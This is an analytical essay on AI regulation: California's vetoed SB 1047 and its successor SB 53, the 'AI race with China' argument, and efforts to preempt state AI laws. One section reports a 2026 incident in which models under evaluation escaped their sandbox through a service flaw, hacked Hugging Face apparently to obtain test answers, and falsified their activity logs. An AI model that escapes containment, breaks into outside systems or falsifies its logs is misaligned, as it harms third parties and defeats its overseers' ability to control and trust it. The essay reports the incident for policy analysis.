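In 2024 the California legislature passed the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act (SB 1047), written by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. Andreessen's two essays did not oppose any particular bill, but he was glad to see this one fail. The case does not fit the critics' charge well, because the people who warned of catastrophe wanted a law, while many of the bill's opponents called the danger speculative.

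### What SB 1047 would have required

The bill applied only to very large models. According to the text reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), the bill covered a model if training it took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost over $100 million. Someone who fine-tuned such a model (trained it further) counted as a developer only if they used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million.

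The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms", including mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also covered harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

Before training a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down, and publish a safety protocol with any secrets redacted. Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to test whether it could cause a critical harm, and release would have been illegal if the risk was unreasonable. From 2026 an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year. Developers would have had to report any safety incident to the state's attorney general within 72 hours. If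 a violation hurt someone, damaged property or imminently threatened public safety, the penalty could have reached 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used for training, or 30 per cent for a repeat violation.

Supporters relied openly on the catastrophe narrative. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, wrote of severe risks from the next generation of AI and called the bill the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024) warned of unprecedented cyberattacks and of AI helping people make biological weapons. Wiener (2024), in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, was more careful and said that extinction was not the bill's focus. The bill's text supports him, since its damage threshold was $500 million, which many hurricanes exceed.

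### Innovation and open models

Business groups mostly objected that the bill would hold back the industry. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) calls the bill's requirements "premature" and a duplication of federal work. SIIA and CTA, two technology trade associations, argued in their *Request for Veto of SB 1047* (2024) that it would hurt California's economy and weaken national security. Zoe Lofgren of California, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, warned Wiener that companies might incorporate elsewhere or keep their models out of the state. In her letter of 7 August (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024), she pointed out that Meta had just withheld an advanced model from Europe because of European rules.

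Wiener answered that people had wrongly predicted an exodus when California passed its privacy law. He added that the bill covered anyone doing business in the state, so companies could not avoid it by moving away. His answer addresses the threat to leave, but not the example of Meta, which had kept a product out of a market. A company could have done the same in California, although it would have given up customers in what Wiener called the world's fifth largest economy.

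Lofgren also worried about open-source models. She wrote that developers would stop publishing them if they were liable for what strangers did with them, and that nobody would build a business on a model its maker could switch off. She had misread the shutdown requirement, which covered only copies under the developer's own control. Her concern about liability was better founded. The developer had to take reasonable care that modified copies, including many that other people had fine-tuned cheaply, would not cause a critical harm. The sponsors' explainer, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, says that a developer could publish a model after testing it and reasonably judging the risk. A cautious lawyer might still have advised against publishing, because nobody can recall a downloaded model.

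NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) objects that the bill regulated the development of models instead of their misuse. Andreessen had taken the same view in his June 2023 essay, where he wanted to ban bad uses as people discovered them. That approach works for fraud but less well for a biological weapon, because the first bad use may be the disaster.

### Hypothetical and demonstrable risks

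Some opponents ridiculed the danger. In *CA Legislature Passes AI Bill* (2024), a policy director at Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, says the legislature was acting on "science fiction fantasies". Lofgren made a more serious objection, writing that the bill was skewed towards hypothetical existential risks and largely ignored demonstrable ones, such as misinformation, discrimination, non-consensual deepfakes, environmental damage and lost jobs. She said there was little scientific evidence that advanced models caused mass casualties, but plenty that AI was already causing discrimination and misinformation.

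On 15 August, eight California Democrats in Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom. According to Roll Call (2024), they repeated the complaint about hypothetical risks and said that methods for understanding and reducing AI's dangers were "still in their infancy". A later letter from House Science Committee Democrats lists Lofgren and Ro Khanna among the signatories.

This is the distraction hypothesis, which O'Sullivan and other critics of the industry use to explain why governments fail to regulate AI. Here eight legislators used it to stop a regulation, and the industry's lobbyists were on their side. Nothing suggests that the eight were insincere, and their list of present harms was accurate. But doing nothing about deepfakes is a reason to reject a bill on cyberattacks only if the legislature has to choose between the two problems.

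California's legislature did not have to choose between SB 1047 and bills on present harms. Wiener explained that Congress often packs many proposals into one large bill, while California usually considers them one at a time. He listed nine other bills from the same session, on subjects that included deepfake pornography, deceptive election material and automated decisions. The session had begun with more than fifty AI bills, and about thirty were still pending. He added that several of the companies opposing SB 1047 also opposed some or all of the others. The California Governor's Office (2024) counted 17 AI bills that Newsom signed within 30 days of the veto announcement. SB 1047 may have received an unfair share of the attention, but it does not seem to have crowded out laws on present harms.

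An organisation can dislike catastrophe talk and still want the laws that such talk produces, as the AI Now Institute shows. Like Lofgren, it complains that worries about existential risk have often eclipsed the material harms of corporate AI. Yet it treats the defeat of SB 1047 as a win for the industry, which in its account fought "even this narrow regulatory intervention" as hard as it could. It also notes that Altman lobbied against the bill fifteen months after telling Congress that regulation was essential.

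### Too early to legislate

Lofgren also made the deferral argument, writing that the legislature should set the bill aside for further study because the standards and tests it relied on did not exist yet. Wiener replied that a federal standards agency had already issued a detailed draft, and that the largest developers had promised this kind of safety testing to the White House and at a summit in Seoul. He said legislators would never pass anything if they waited for standards to become completely clear.

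People often cite Anthropic for the deferral argument as well. The company at first offered to support SB 1047 only if legislators amended it. It objected to a new state division that would have issued detailed guidance, and to penalties before any harm had occurred. Legislators removed the division and narrowed the penalties, but kept other powers that worried the company. Anthropic (2024) then told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though the company was not certain. Its letter also called the youth of AI safety as a science "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early", a line people have quoted since.

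In context, the line does not argue for waiting. It comes in a list of the bill's benefits and is followed by the point that a young science is also a reason to push companies to invest in it. Anthropic expected that serious misuse might be possible in as little as one to three years. It wanted a law that made companies write safety plans, tell the truth about them and face some liability if the plans were poor. More detailed rules could follow, perhaps in two or three years. But Anthropic also asked for concessions that suited it, complaining that the incident-reporting deadlines were too short and the whistleblower protections too broad.

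Yew and Judge (2025) open *Anti-Regulatory AI* with the "too early" line and read it as part of a pattern in which companies offer safety techniques in place of binding law. Their framework comes from the legal scholar Tim Wu, who in 2003 studied how the makers of file-sharing software designed it to get around copyright law. Wu distinguished avoidance, which makes an existing law easier to escape, from change, which secures a more favourable law in future. He thought of change mainly as lobbying, but Yew and Judge argue that technical work can now have the same effect.

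Most of their examples of avoidance concern data. In 2018 Google and Mastercard matched encrypted records to find out whether people who saw an online ad later bought the product in a shop. Google could say that the encryption hid people's identities, yet it still learned more about how its advertising influenced them. Federated learning trains a model on users' own devices, so the company never collects the raw data. Google told the EU in 2021 that such privacy techniques would make it hard to give regulators the access to datasets that the draft AI Act required.

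On change, Yew and Judge look at open models, alignment, and evaluations, which test what a model can do. Google asked the EU to leave open-source software out of the AI Act, and the final law exempts much of it. Yew and Judge find the argument about evaluations circular. Companies describe their tests as rigorous enough to use in deciding when a model needs stronger safeguards, but also as so immature that governments should fund more research instead of imposing rules. Both descriptions support voluntary commitments. A test may be useful inside a company and still too crude for a court to rely on, but a company that takes this position should explain the difference.

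Yew and Judge accept that the techniques can be useful. Encryption, for example, can protect people's messages and also spare a company the trouble of answering subpoenas, and they want regulators to notice both effects. This caveat makes their paper more convincing than a general accusation of bad faith, but it also limits what the paper can show, since a technique that *could* weaken a law may not have done so.

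The Anthropic letter is one of their weaker examples, because in it Anthropic told a governor that a binding bill was probably worth having. The safety protocols in SB 1047 also resembled the voluntary frameworks that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had already adopted. In this case, those frameworks gave legislators something to make compulsory. Lofgren's letter fits the theory better, although she is a legislator, not a company.

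### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he argued that it regulated models by their size and cost instead of by the risks they posed. He said smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions, and that it applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions.

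The point about small models is a reason to widen the bill, which the industry would have liked even less. The point about settings is better, but whether it applies depends on where the danger comes from. Hiring software is dangerous because of how an employer uses it, while a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous mostly because of what it can do, so it is risky whether a hospital or a hobbyist is using it.

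Newsom agreed with Wiener that California should act before a major disaster, and he rejected the view that there was no problem to solve. But he wanted any law to rest on evidence about where AI systems were heading. He praised federal work to "guard against demonstrable risks to public safety", the same phrase Lofgren had used to Wiener in August. The match suggests that the argument about hypothetical risks reached the governor's office. It does not prove that the argument decided the veto, since Newsom also mentioned that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and business groups had lobbied him hard.

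Andreessen thanked Newsom for siding with "economic growth, and freedom to compute". Lofgren also welcomed the veto in a statement from House Science Committee Democrats, and said Congress should handle the matter.

### From the expert report to SB 53

Newsom then convened a group of AI experts, whose 2025 California Report on Frontier AI Policy proposed an approach called "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains that the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices, since they have most of the expertise, and gives public bodies the means to check what companies claim. This is a possible answer to the deferral argument, because legislators who lack the evidence to write detailed rules can begin with a law that makes companies produce it.

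In July 2025 Wiener rebuilt another of his bills, SB 53, around the experts' recommendations (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lobbying weakened the bill before it passed. According to a California State Assembly analysis, late amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and excused false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith. They also kept risk assessments confidential for models that a company uses only internally, and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm. Anthropic supported the bill, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

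| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Frontier developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue |
| Harm it aims to prevent | Mass casualties, or $500 million in damage | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or $1 billion in damage |
| Published safety plan | Required | Required |
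| Releasing a model with an unreasonable risk | Illegal | No ban |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | Not required |
| Reporting an incident | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
| Largest penalty | 10% of training compute cost, 30% for a repeat | $1 million per violation |
| Plan for a public computing cluster | Yes | Yes |

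Anthropic had asked in 2024 for longer reporting deadlines and narrower whistleblower protections, and SB 53 has both. Winshell (2025) argues in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that the late changes left too few employees with real protection. A $1 million penalty is small enough for the largest developers to count as a business expense.

### How SB 53 has worked in 2026

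The law took effect on 1 January 2026. In February a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without following the company's own safety commitments, which SB 53 had made legally binding (Fortune, 2026). Altman had said the model was the company's first to reach its "high" risk category for cybersecurity. In September the group complained that OpenAI had not published promised risk assessments for its Astra models, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). These are accusations, but without SB 53 the group would have had no legal violation to allege.

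The reporting duty failed its first big test. In July, OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with the filters that normally block hacking switched off. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models found an unknown flaw in the one service that connected their closed test environment to the outside. They used it to reach the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently because they reasoned that it might hold the test answers. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 automated actions within hours and stopped the attack itself, days before OpenAI traced it to its own models.

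OpenAI had no duty under SB 53 to report any of this. A state emergency official told a hearing in August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) lists four kinds of reportable incident. Two involve death or bodily injury, one from stolen or altered model weights and the other from loss of control. A third requires harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer in a way that increases catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, but they did so during an evaluation, and SB 53 excludes deception during evaluations.

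Wiener believes that SB 1047 would have covered the hack, and its text gives him a good case. It defined a safety incident to include a model acting on its own without a user's request, or a critical failure of technical controls, if either demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. It made no exception for tests. OpenAI could have disputed whether this hack increased that risk, but it would have had 72 hours to decide. It is much less clear whether SB 1047 would have prevented the hack. Auditors might have found the weak point in the test environment during an annual audit, or missed it as OpenAI did.

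Newsom wanted rules to depend on where people deploy a system, but nobody had deployed the models in the hack for that task. They were taking a test inside the company that built them. The late amendments to SB 53 had a similar weakness, because a law that applies only after actual harm can't require reports of near misses, which are often the best warning of worse accidents.

Wiener told Mission Local that the people who called his warnings science fiction had been wrong. He is right about the kind of danger, since AI models escaped their developer's control and attacked another company less than two years after legislators called such risks hypothetical. The harm has not yet reached the scale he warned about, as there is no sign that the hack killed anyone or did anything like $500 million in damage. Lofgren's statement that there was little evidence of mass casualties was accurate in 2024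 and still is, but it was little help in predicting the hack.

In August, after the hack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). It said that the rules should go beyond reporting (Fortune, 2026). The state attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the incident that month and subpoenaed the company in late September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He may learn things that outside researchers could not, because OpenAI let them study the attack on the condition that they did not examine how well its safeguards had worked or how it had responded.

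It is still hard to tell whether companies obey the rest of the law. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying. Incident reports are confidential, and the public sees only an anonymised yearly summary. New York and Illinois have nevertheless passed similar laws, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. Lofgren and Khanna told Mission Local that they did not regret opposing SB 1047. Khanna still thinks the federal government should regulate AI, but Congress has passed no comprehensive law. Some in Washington have instead tried to override state laws.

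## The claim that regulation would hand the AI race to China

In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to protect AI companies from state laws such as SB 1047, although Newsom had vetoed that bill less than six months earlier. The company's main reason was that China would gain if American firms had to comply. Technology companies had used this argument before. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites Mark Zuckerberg's notes for his 2018 Senate testimony, which included the point that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. By 2025, senators and the vice president were making the same argument about AI.

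### What OpenAI and Google asked for

The White House had invited comments on a planned AI Action Plan. In OpenAI's response, Lehane (2025), its vice president for global affairs, wrote that AGI was approaching and that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". He also predicted a great leap in prosperity, but he said people would enjoy it only if they were protected from autocratic powers and from "layers of laws and bureaucracy", naming both threats in the same sentence.

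Lehane listed China's ability to marshal money, energy and data quickly among its advantages. He argued that China also benefited because states could enforce their AI laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones, and because Chinese developers would probably ignore copyright rules that American developers had to follow.

He therefore asked that companies volunteering to work with the federal government on security be protected from liability and from state rules on the security of frontier models. He also asked the government to defend training on copyrighted work as fair use, the American doctrine that allows some copying without permission. If Chinese developers could use all the data and American ones could not, he wrote, "the race for AI is effectively over".

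That argument ignores that companies could still pay for the books and articles if courts rejected fair use, as they pay for chips and electricity. Licences might be slow to negotiate or too expensive for a small company, but Lehane does not estimate their cost or how much worse a model would be without the material. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* points out that OpenAI and Meta both cited the rise of DeepSeek, the Chinese company that released the R1 model in January 2025, to justify policies they had sought before they had heard of the company. DeepSeek can't have been the original reason for those policies, though they may still be good ones.

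Lehane is also vague about how much state laws slow anyone down. He counted 781 AI bills in the states that year and said the patchwork "risks bogging down innovation", but his only precise figure for a delay is for federal security approval of cloud software, which he wrote takes 12 to 18 months, against one to three months in the private sector. He also favoured regulation that would slow China, by keeping advanced chips out of the country and coordinating a worldwide ban on Huawei's chips.

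Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) was calmer. It warned that America's lead was "not assured" and that policy would decide the outcome of a global competition, but it put more weight on what AI could do for medicine, science and the economy. Google asked for federal preemption of state laws that affect frontier models, copyright exceptions for training, and privacy exemptions for publicly available information. It also complained that a Biden-era export rule on AI chips overburdened American cloud companies. Just Security's comparison of the submissions lists preemption among the recurring requests.

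### Vance, Cruz and the Action Plan

A month earlier, at the AI Action Summit in Paris, Vice President Vance had said he was there to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and warned that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025). PBS's *Vance rails against excessive regulation at Paris AI summit* reports that he compared AI to the steam engine and said the new industrial revolution would never happen if overregulation deterred innovators.

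Grabien's *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris* quotes Vance accusing hostile foreign powers of using AI to censor speech and spy on users. But he directed his demands for lighter regulation at America's allies. He attacked the EU's privacy law and its Digital Services Act, and said the United States "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments putting more pressure on its technology companies. More than 60 countries, including China, signed the summit's declaration on responsible AI, but the United States and Britain refused.

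Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, made the link to China much more directly at a hearing in May 2025. He said that whoever leads in AI will shape the century's global order and that America "has to beat China", according to the committee's official record, *Winning the AI Race* (2025). He offered a choice between entrepreneurial freedom and "the command and control policies of Europe". As evidence, he cited the light regulation of the early internet and said that the American and European economies were about the same size in 1993, but the American one is now more than 50 per cent larger.

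Cruz attributed nearly all of that difference to technology and shale drilling. Digital regulation has nothing to do with shale, and he gave no reason to think it explains most of the rest. The legal scholar Anu Bradford, on whom Abiri relies, blames Europe's technology gap mainly on fragmented capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and inflexible labour markets. She accepts that digital rules impose real costs, especially on small firms.

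Cruz wanted a "regulatory sandbox", which lets companies try things out under relaxed rules. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership* describes the bill he introduced that September, under which companies could apply to have federal rules changed or waived, with safeguards covering health, public safety and fraud. In Fox Business' *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*, he too warned of catastrophe, though from a Chinese victory rather than from AI itself. He also said that all four industry witnesses at his hearing had agreed that European-style rules would be disastrous.

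People who want to beat China can still disagree about regulation. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the committee, shared that goal but concluded that Congress should spend more on research and pass technical-standards bills that had stalled the year before.

The Trump administration's *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, recommended withholding federal AI money from states with "burdensome AI regulations", while respecting states' rights. LawAI, a legal research institute, preferred this to the near-total ban on state AI rules that the Senate had just rejected. The plan also supported research into how to understand and control AI systems, and government tests of frontier models, both of which Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* praises. A contributor to Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan* noted that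 the administration was meanwhile making deep cuts to the National Science Foundation, to which the plan assigned much of the research. Those cuts seem inconsistent with a real fear of losing a technology race.

### Whether a lead lasts

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, does not dispute that the countries are competing. He argues that deregulation would help one of them win only if three assumptions hold: a lead gained through speed lasts, rules slow developers enough to matter, and reaching the frontier first adds more to a country's security than lightly governed AI takes away.

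His main evidence for the first is how quickly China caught up. Stanford's 2025 AI Index tracked scores on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The best American model led the best Chinese one by 9.3 per cent in January 2024 and by 1.7 per cent in February 2025.

Arena scores work like chess ratings, so those percentages don't directly show how often people prefer one model to another. If the leading model has a rating of 1,400, a 9.3 per cent lead means that people prefer it in about 68 per cent of comparisons, and a 1.7 per cent lead means that they prefer it in about 53 per cent. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects, the gap fell from 17.5 points to 0.3 during 2024. Exams like that exaggerate convergence, because once the best models get nearly everything right, they have little room to improve while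 the others catch up.

China closed the gap despite having roughly a tenth of America's AI computing power and, in 2024, $9.3 billion in private AI investment compared with America's $109 billion. Abiri attributes this to falling costs, open publication and researchers who take their knowledge with them when they change jobs. The price of running a model at a given level fell 280-fold in about two years. He also cites DeepSeek, which reported spending about $6 million on training, though he accepts that developing the model probably cost far more. Lehane wrote in his submission that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year, which supports Abiri's explanation because lower costs help competitors catch up as well as benefiting customers.

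Abiri was right that a lead is short, but the American lead has not disappeared. Abiri's figures end in February 2025, and their trend implied that Chinese models would catch up within months. In late 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, are Chinese, and they still trail the strongest American models by some months. The gap may be larger than public comparisons show, because the leading labs also have stronger models that they have not released.

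His evidence also doesn't show what the lead would have been under different rules. It shows that rivals catch up quickly, which makes extra speed less valuable, but a country that is always a few months ahead might still lose that lead by slowing down.

### How much rules slow companies down

Abiri's second argument is that good regulation often speeds up innovation. His evidence for this is much more mixed. IBM reported that adopting shared standards on where data came from cut by 58 per cent the time it spent clearing outside data for use, but it was describing its own voluntary programme. He also cites a survey in which 57 per cent of institutional investors wanted regulatory clarity, but the survey was about digital assets, which include cryptocurrency.

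He has better evidence from Britain's financial regulator, which let new firms test products in a sandbox. The regulator authorised these firms 40 per cent faster than usual, and one study found that taking part raised their funding by 15 per cent. But Cruz also proposed a sandbox, and Lehane asked for one for American start-ups. The British example shows that a regulator can help companies while supervising them, but not that they would do equally well under the full set of rules.

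Abiri relies most on environmental law. He cites a meta-analysis of 58 studies to argue that environmental rules encourage innovation, and he credits California's zero-emission vehicle mandate with starting the electric car boom and helping to produce Tesla. The comparison has two weaknesses. California's mandate created demand for a new kind of car, whereas requiring a lab to publish its safety plan creates little new demand. The car industry's gains also took many years, so they would do little to reassure someone worried about losing six months.

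Drug regulation is a better example for his argument, but it also shows the argument's limits. After Congress gave the US drug regulator industry fees and firm timetables, its median review time fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9. A well-funded regulator can evidently work much faster. But a 9.9-month review before every release could still erase the American lead in AI. That is a serious objection to licensing each new model, but not to SB 1047 or SB 53, since neither made companies wait for official approval.

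Abiri admits that bad rules can do real damage. He says the Dodd-Frank Act, which Andreessen also cites as a warning, raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year and hit small banks hardest. He thinks the design of a rule matters far more than whether there is one. That is sensible, but it means he has not refuted the race argument for every rule. Lehane has also not shown that the argument holds for all 781 bills.

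### China's own rules

The clearest example in Abiri's article of regulation delaying an AI product comes from China. The country's Interim Measures for generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, require companies that offer such AI to the public to go through security assessments, file details of their algorithms with the state and uphold "core socialist values". Baidu, the search company, had to hold back its chatbot Ernie for roughly six months while regulators finished their assessment.

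Abiri takes this example from *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2025 paper on the rhetoric and reality of the AI race. Ó hÉigeartaigh describes the measures as "quite heavy-handed" and reports that analysts in China feared they would slow Chinese firms more than Western ones. Abiri, again citing him, says the story of a race persists because it suits companies that want less oversight and politicians who want a simple story, and because the public is already inclined to see rivals everywhere.

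The Chinese measures disprove one common version of the race argument, which assumes that China would not regulate its own companies. In January 2025 David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, complained that Biden's executive order had burdened American companies "without asking whether China would do the same. (Obviously not.)" By then, China's binding rules had been in force for seventeen months. Chinese companies had gained ground under them, which fits Mulgan's point about China.

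China's experience is weaker evidence about how much regulation holds back AI developers. Chinese models might have caught up sooner without the measures. Much of the burden comes from political censorship, so it is a poor guide to how burdensome a safety test would be. The rules apply to products for the public, so a laboratory could train a powerful model and use it internally without having to follow them. Beijing also softened the measures before they took effect, dropping a general licensing requirement from the draft, and the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang thinks this leniency may give Chinese firms a short-term advantage. Approvals also became faster over time. Eleven companies had cleared the process within a few weeks of its start, and 346 services had registered by March 2025.

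Abiri describes China's AI rules in two conflicting ways. He presents them as strict when arguing that American firms do not face an unregulated rival, but says Beijing is trimming them to stay competitive when arguing that the race weakens law everywhere. Both descriptions are partly true, because China is strict about content and more relaxed about development. The competition is also real. Xi Jinping told officials in 2018 to take the lead in core AI technologies, and he called AI a strategic technology again in April 2025.

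### Whether arriving first makes a country safer

Abiri answers his third question, about security, with a timetable that Dario Amodei gave the Senate in 2023. The near-term dangers are disinformation and cyberattacks. Within a few years AI might help far more people make biological weapons, and after that comes the possibility of AGI that nobody controls. Abiri argues that deregulation removes the defences at each stage. For example, labels that record where a video came from work only if many companies use them, and voluntary promises have produced little. His example of disinformation is a fake image of an explosion near the Pentagon that briefly moved the stock market in May 2023.

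His own evidence on the American lead weakens this case. If Chinese developers can match an American model within months, and anyone can download the result, a foreign propagandist or terrorist could just wait for a model that American law does not cover. Rules on American developers would then only delay such misuse. That delay can still be useful because it gives software companies time to fix flaws and health agencies time to prepare.

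Other rules avoid the problem. Laws that require DNA suppliers to check their orders, or social media platforms to label fakes, work whichever country's model was used, and they take no time away from the engineers training the next model. The race argument has very little force against such rules, so a politician who invokes China to oppose *all* AI regulation is claiming too much.

### When a few months could matter

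A better version of the race argument accepts that leads are short. Lehane wrote that the time needed to improve an AI model keeps shrinking. If AI also helps to build better AI, a lead of a few months could matter much more than it does now.

Suppose each doubling of capability takes three-quarters as long as the one before, and the first takes a year. A rival six months behind trails by half a doubling at the end of that year. After three and a half years the rival is still six months behind, but it now trails by almost two and a half doublings, which makes the leader about five times as capable. A rule that set back only the leader, by two months, would leave the leader less than three times as capable. If every doubling took a year, the rival would stay half a doubling behind throughout.

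Abiri concedes that the sacrifice might be rational if a year of superiority brought decisive benefits, such as securing critical infrastructure or a breakthrough in defence. He doubts that it would, but nobody has shown that it wouldn't, and a government could reasonably worry about a small chance of permanent military inferiority.

But the argument then depends on how long a particular rule would delay AI development. As with the opportunity-cost argument, a compulsory pause or a long licensing review would cause far more delay than a duty to publish a safety plan or report accidents. If AI progresses fast enough to make a lead valuable, mistakes also become more harmful, because there is less time to notice that a system is behaving dangerously. And since a lead is worth nothing if a rival steals the model, people worried about China had good reason to support SB 1047's rule on securing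 models.

Google has moved some way towards this view. Its paper *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (June 2026) proposes an industry-funded regulator for frontier AI under federal oversight. Developers would have to meet safety standards before releasing a model and undergo annual audits. Fifteen months earlier, Google had complained that policymakers paid too much attention to AI's risks. It now says that recent advances in cybersecurity and biology have made safeguards necessary.

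The proposal is friendly to the industry. Company representatives would sit on the regulator's board, audit reports would stay confidential, and firms could respond to criticisms before an auditor finished the report. Google still writes of a "global race" and calls missing out on AI's benefits the greatest risk of all, but it has accepted annual audits like those in SB 1047. As in 2025, it thinks the federal government, rather than the states, should take the lead on frontier AI.

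## The campaign to override US state AI laws, 2025–2026

In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to bar states from regulating AI for ten years as part of President Trump's budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill. Two months earlier, OpenAI had asked the White House for relief from state rules on frontier models for companies that volunteered to work with the federal government. The moratorium went much further, since it set no conditions for companies and covered hiring software as well as frontier models.

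Budget bills of this kind need only a simple majority in the Senate, while most other bills need 60 of the 100 votes. Senators nevertheless voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). That margin overstates the opposition, because most of the moratorium's supporters must have given up and voted with the majority.

Ted Cruz led the effort in the Senate. According to Quinlan, he claimed that state regulation would impede the market's growth. This is an ordinary economic argument that someone could make about trucking or insurance, but he had also told his committee in May that America "has to beat China".

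### What the moratorium would have suspended

Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that the moratorium would have overridden all state AI laws that were not "generally applicable" and put "essentially nothing" in their place. States could still have enforced generally applicable laws, such as a ban on fraud that covers fraudsters whether or not they use AI, but not laws written for AI.

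Colorado's SB 205, passed in 2024, is one of the laws it would have suspended. It covers AI that is a "substantial factor" in a "consequential decision" about someone's job, education, loan, insurance or access to government services. A bank that uses AI to judge loan applications has to write a plan for managing the risks and assess the likely effects of each use. The software's developer has to give the bank the information it needs to do this. Either can be liable for negligence if the system discriminates.

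Another such law, California's SB 942, deals with watermarks in AI-generated content, which can help people recognise deepfakes. Quinlan lists deepfake scams and algorithmic discrimination among the harms that state leaders said they were addressing because Congress had not.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues at length against SB 205 in its essay *How state AI regulations threaten innovation, free speech, and knowledge creation*. The essay compares such laws to punishing a library because a bigot borrowed its books. That analogy suits a chatbot better than software that scores loan applicants, and SB 205 also puts duties on the lender, who corresponds to the bigot in the analogy.

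R Street Institute has a better argument when it points out that discrimination is already illegal. It quotes Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under Biden: "There is no AI exemption to the laws on the books." The moratorium would have left those laws in place. But a person denied a loan by a program can sue only if she suspects discrimination and can find evidence of it. The assessments that SB 205 requires could supply some of that evidence, or lead the bank to fix the system first.

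State attorneys general, privacy groups and more than 260 state legislators opposed the moratorium, which they called "reckless". Their main objection was that Congress wanted to remove the states' protections without providing any of its own. That objection did not depend on whether AI would cure diseases or whether China was catching up.

### Fifty sets of rules

The patchwork argument is the most common one for overriding state laws. Companies sell the same model in every state, but each state can define its terms differently and require different documents. Complying with all of them costs money, and start-ups have fewer lawyers than Google to do the work. The argument does not depend on any prediction about AI, and people outside the industry make it too. Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, who signed SB 205, has asked Congress for a "cohesive federal approach" that would preempt conflicting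 state rules.

To put a figure on the cost, R Street Institute cites a European think tank's estimate that the EU's AI Act could add up to 17 per cent to what a company spends on AI, with 5 to 15 per cent being more typical. The estimate predates ChatGPT, and R Street Institute suspects that the real cost is now higher. But the AI Act is a single strict law for the whole EU, so its cost is little guide to the extra cost of having many different laws.

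Suppose a company would spend $100,000 complying with one state's law. If 20 states passed identical laws, it could reuse nearly all the paperwork and would still spend about $100,000. If each of the other 19 states made it redo a tenth of the work, the total would be $290,000. The patchwork would account for $190,000 of that, which a single federal law with the same content would save. The moratorium would have saved the whole $290,000, but only by removing the law's protection as well.

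State laws were also less varied than the number of bills suggests. Legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025, but most bills never pass. The R Street Institute itself calls many of the discrimination bills "lookalikes" of Colorado's, and describes a working group in which over 200 legislators from more than 45 states coordinated their drafts. According to Bullock, the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois have substantially identical transparency rules. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state proposals failed, while modest ones that resembled industry practice became law.

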